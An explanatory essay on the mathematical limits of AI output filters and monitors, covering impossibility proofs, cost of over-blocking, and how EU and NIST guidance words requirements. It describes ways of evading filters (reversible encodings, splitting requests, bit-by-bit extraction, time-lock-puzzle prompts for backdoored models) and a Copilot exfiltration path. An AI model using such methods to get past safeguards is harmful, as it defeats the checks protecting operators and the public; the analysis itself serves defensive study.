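Amer and colleagues also prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can examine any filter's code and always determine correctly whether the filter is sound. This applies even to the account-number rule, since infinitely many texts contain the number. An auditor can still prove that a particular filter is sound, especially if it is short, but a regulator couldn't build a program that correctly approves or rejects every filter companies submit.

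### Stopping an action instead of judging a text

Amer and colleagues define a monitor as software that watches a running program and can stop it before its next action. Their theorem for monitors resembles the one for filters. An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions the policy forbids.

To enforce the file-deletion rule exactly, a filter would have to predict everything the program will ever do, which is impossible. A monitor only has to look at the next action and stop the program if that action is a deletion. It prevents every deletion and never stops a program that deletes nothing. This is a mathematical reason to put controls where a system acts, as CaMeL does with its checks before each tool call.

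The result holds only if someone specifies the forbidden actions in advance and the monitor observes every action and can stop each one in time. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the control on outgoing requests failed to observe every action, because the browser could observe the request to an approved Microsoft service but not the service's own request to the attacker.

An exact monitor is also impossible if the forbidden action is delivering a text with a forbidden meaning. Suppose a program writes a file and sends it to a customer. Both actions are ordinary, and any harm comes from what the file contains. The monitor would have to judge the file before it was sent, which no filter can do exactly for every policy. But if the file is a program, a second monitor on the customer's computer can still stop the deletion.

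Exact enforcement also covers only the rule as written. The bank probably wants to prevent unwanted deletions, and whether a deletion is unwanted depends on what the customer intended. A monitor could stop every deletion and ask the customer first, but this would annoy customers who want to remove old statements. The theorem is therefore a reason to use controls on actions when a company can describe the harm as an action, such as a transfer to an unconfirmed payee. It doesn't help with a forged payslip, where the text itself is the harm.

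### Forbidden content in disguise or in parts

Three years earlier, in *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had applied Rice's theorem to language models that write programs. They concluded that no filter can reliably recognise every program with forbidden behaviour. Because the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, they added a result for outputs of limited length.

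That result concerns content that a user can decode. It has three assumptions. The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes, the user may know how to reverse it, and a disguised version of a forbidden text counts as forbidden too. Let $\Sigma^n$ be the set of all texts of at most $n$ tokens, and $P$ the set of permitted ones. Glukhov and colleagues prove that

$$P=\emptyset\quad\text{or}\quad P=\Sigma^n$$

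so the policy has to forbid everything or permit everything.

Suppose a policy permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, there is a reversible transformation that turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. A filter that reads only the output can't detect whether the model has applied this transformation. If the user might know how to reverse it, the permitted text has to count as forbidden too.

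An exact filter exists for any fixed set of forbidden texts of limited length. This is consistent with the result of Glukhov and colleagues, who let the policy depend on what the reader can decode, so the same sentence may be harmless to one person and forbidden for another.

The proof allows any reversible transformation, including one invented to turn a particular forbidden text into "Good morning". To describe that transformation, a user would already need the forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers usually don't know the permitted outputs in advance and have to use more general methods. They also accept that models may make mistakes when transforming text, though tools that run code can help. The result doesn't apply to filters that read the prompt and the answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. The proof is therefore a good reason to distrust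 filters that read only answers, but a weaker argument against filters in general.

Their other argument applies even to rules about exact strings. A user can ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. For example, someone forging a payslip could ask for the layout in one conversation and a tax calculation in another. A filter that checks each conversation separately can't tell that the same person wants both for a forgery, and blocking either request would also block payroll clerks who need the same help for their work.

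Even if a filter permits only two different answers, they can represent 0 and 1, so a user could in principle get any text out of the model one bit at a time, provided the model cooperates and nothing blocks the requests. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations, which a bank could easily notice or prevent with a limit on each account.

Splitting a request is more practical when the parts are larger, but the user then has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat forbidden output as a security problem, and use access controls and user monitoring as well as better classifiers.

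### Filters that don't have enough time

A filter can also fail because the necessary computation takes too long. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have to be efficient. In its main setting, a company puts a filter in front of a powerful model it doesn't trust. The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings. This resembles the usual commercial arrangement, in which the filter has to be cheap to run.

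They proved that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts that such a filter can't distinguish from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that take a long, predictable time to solve. The best-known kind asks for

$$r^{2^t}\bmod n$$

which means squaring the number $r$ a total of $t$ times and keeping the remainder after division by $n$. Whoever made the puzzle knows the two prime numbers that multiply to give $n$, and can use them to take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that anyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

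A model with enough time to solve such a puzzle could read a harmful request locked inside it. The faster filter couldn't detect that the prompt contained a request. A filter with as much time as the model could also solve the puzzle, so an exact filter may exist in principle even though no efficient one does.

Ball and colleagues proved four further results. Some cover every filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length. Computer scientists use this as a generous definition of "efficient".

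| Type of filter | What the proof assumes | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Checks prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those that run much faster than the model |
| Checks prompts | One-way functions exist, and the model shares a secret key with the attacker | All that run in polynomial time |
| Checks prompts | Public-key encryption exists, and the model has a public key that the attacker uses | All that run in polynomial time |
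| Checks prompts and answers | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the filter can't consult whatever determines harm | All efficient ones, even those that run for longer than the model |
| Rewrites prompts | A hidden watermark survives the filter's edits | Efficient ones limited to those edits |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on such functions, so the mathematical assumptions are fairly safe, but the assumptions about the model are less so. Ball and colleagues prove that some models defeat every efficient filter, and they admit that the one they construct may be contrived. There is no reason to expect an ordinary model to look for puzzles in its prompts and follow the instructions hidden in them. The closest real counterpart would be a model with a backdoor, planted by a dishonest developer or through poisoned data.

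They reply that weaknesses which look artificial in theory have later turned up in practice. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that had seemed purely theoretical. This is a reason to be careful with models from untrusted sources, but it isn't evidence that filters fail on any model now in use.

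The result about answers is harder to apply because it assumes that neither the model nor the filter has access to whatever determines whether an answer is harmful. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs. Both a filter and a human reader might well miss that recommendation.

They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that a model's judgement can't be separated from its intelligence. Their theorems support a narrower conclusion, that no external filter works for every possible model. Anthropic's probe is outside their main setting because it reads the model's activations, so the theorems don't establish whether such a probe would work.

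### Average error and limited length

None of these proofs establishes how often a filter errs in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show that the error rate can be arbitrarily small, even when the policy is undecidable and the filter is sound, meaning that it never passes a forbidden output. Suppose a finite collection of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of a chatbot's outputs. A filter that passes only the permitted texts in that collection would be sound and would wrongly block less than 0.1% of outputs.

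Such a collection exists for any pattern of use. But if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can determine which texts the policy permits in every collection. The proof therefore shows that accurate filters exist, but it doesn't give a general method for building one.

Real products also limit the length of an answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are about $10^{5000}$ possible answers of the maximum length. Because this number is finite, a complete list of the forbidden answers exists mathematically, and so does an exact filter. No algorithm can produce that filter from the length limit alone when the underlying policy is undecidable. But Amer and colleagues caution that an exact filter for a particular product isn't necessarily slow or impossible to find.

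A company therefore can't use the theorem to excuse a poor filter. For example, better engineering could prevent many of the medical fact-checker's false alarms.

A low average error is not enough when someone is looking for the exceptions, however. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a given use comes from an attacker, $\sigma$ the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the filter, and $\lambda$ the minimum loss when that happens. If no other use produces a negative loss, then

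$$\text{expected loss per use}\ge\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

In the bank's earlier example, 100 of 100,000 daily messages were attacks, so $\alpha=0.001$. If 1% of attacks succeed and each successful one costs at least £5,000, the bank loses on average at least £5,000 a day, or 5p per message, even though the filter is right about almost every message.

### How to word a requirement

Amer and colleagues advise against requiring that a system never output something defined by its meaning or effect, because no inspection of outputs can guarantee this in general. A better requirement should specify the error rate the company will tolerate, the use in which it applies, the adversary it assumes and who reviews the mistakes.

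The bank's requirement might begin as "the chatbot must never help anyone commit fraud". With invented figures, a usable version could be:

- The chatbot sends no money to a new payee until the customer confirms it.
- In ordinary customer traffic, the filter blocks at most one harmless message in 200.
- At most one skilled tester in 50 obtains a convincing forged document, given a verified account, 100 attempts and no access to the filter's code.
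- The fraud team reviews every known success and every complaint about a blocked message.

Software can enforce the rule about payees exactly because it concerns an action, but the limits on blocked messages and forged documents depend on meaning, so the bank has to measure whether it meets them. To be 95% confident that fewer than one tester in 50 succeeds, it would need about 150 independent testers with no successes, since $0.98^{150}\approx 0.05$. Nearly that many people actively took part in Anthropic's first bounty programme. Verifying a low error rate therefore takes many testers, and the result holds only for attackers who resemble them.

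The limit on blocked messages matters for safety as well as convenience. Amer and colleagues warn that over-blocking can cause harm, for example by withholding a remedy from a medical researcher or an unfamiliar method from someone looking for a security flaw. It can also suppress criticism that would have exposed a fault in the policy. Users can't easily judge this loss because they never receive the blocked text.

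They make clear that this warning is an ethical argument and not part of the theorem. The outputs that a sound filter wrongly blocks may be worthless. For an undecidable policy, nobody can guarantee that a sound filter will pass every permitted output someone might need. Any permitted output might be needed, so the filter would have to pass them all, which would make it exact. But several answers can often meet the same need, and a company could reasonably promise to pass at least one of them.

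The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses looser wording. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The chapter on safety applies only to developers of the most advanced models, so it wouldn't cover the bank. That chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaks as an example.

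| What Amer and colleagues recommend | What the EU code requires or encourages |
|---|---|
| A tolerated error rate | "Sufficient" robustness, with a safety margin in case someone gets past the safeguards; estimates of risk may be in words, such as "moderate" |
| A stated use | A description of how people use the model and how the company expects them to use it |
| A stated adversary | Scenarios for each major risk; an explicit list of threat actors for security measures against theft and unauthorised access |
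| An account of what over-blocking costs | A preamble that favours targeted safeguards which don't unduly reduce useful biomedical abilities |

By using the word "sufficiently", the code avoids requiring the impossible, but two companies with very different filters could both claim to meet the requirement. The code partly makes up for this by requiring each company to send the EU's AI Office a report. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, describe the limitations of the company's safeguards and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A company could include measured error rates, which the AI Office could compare much more easily than verbal descriptions.

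The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) bases its advice on a separate proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns the limits of what a finite set of mathematical rules can prove. He argues that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. His definition also requires the system to process acceptable prompts, so blocking all prompts would not be a counterexample.

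NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and limit the damage from attacks that succeed. Vassilev aims to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. Continued testing and updating supplements a stated error rate, which may become outdated as attackers learn. The EU code also requires a company to update its report if it has reason to believe that its justification no longer holds, and usually at least every six months for its most capable models.
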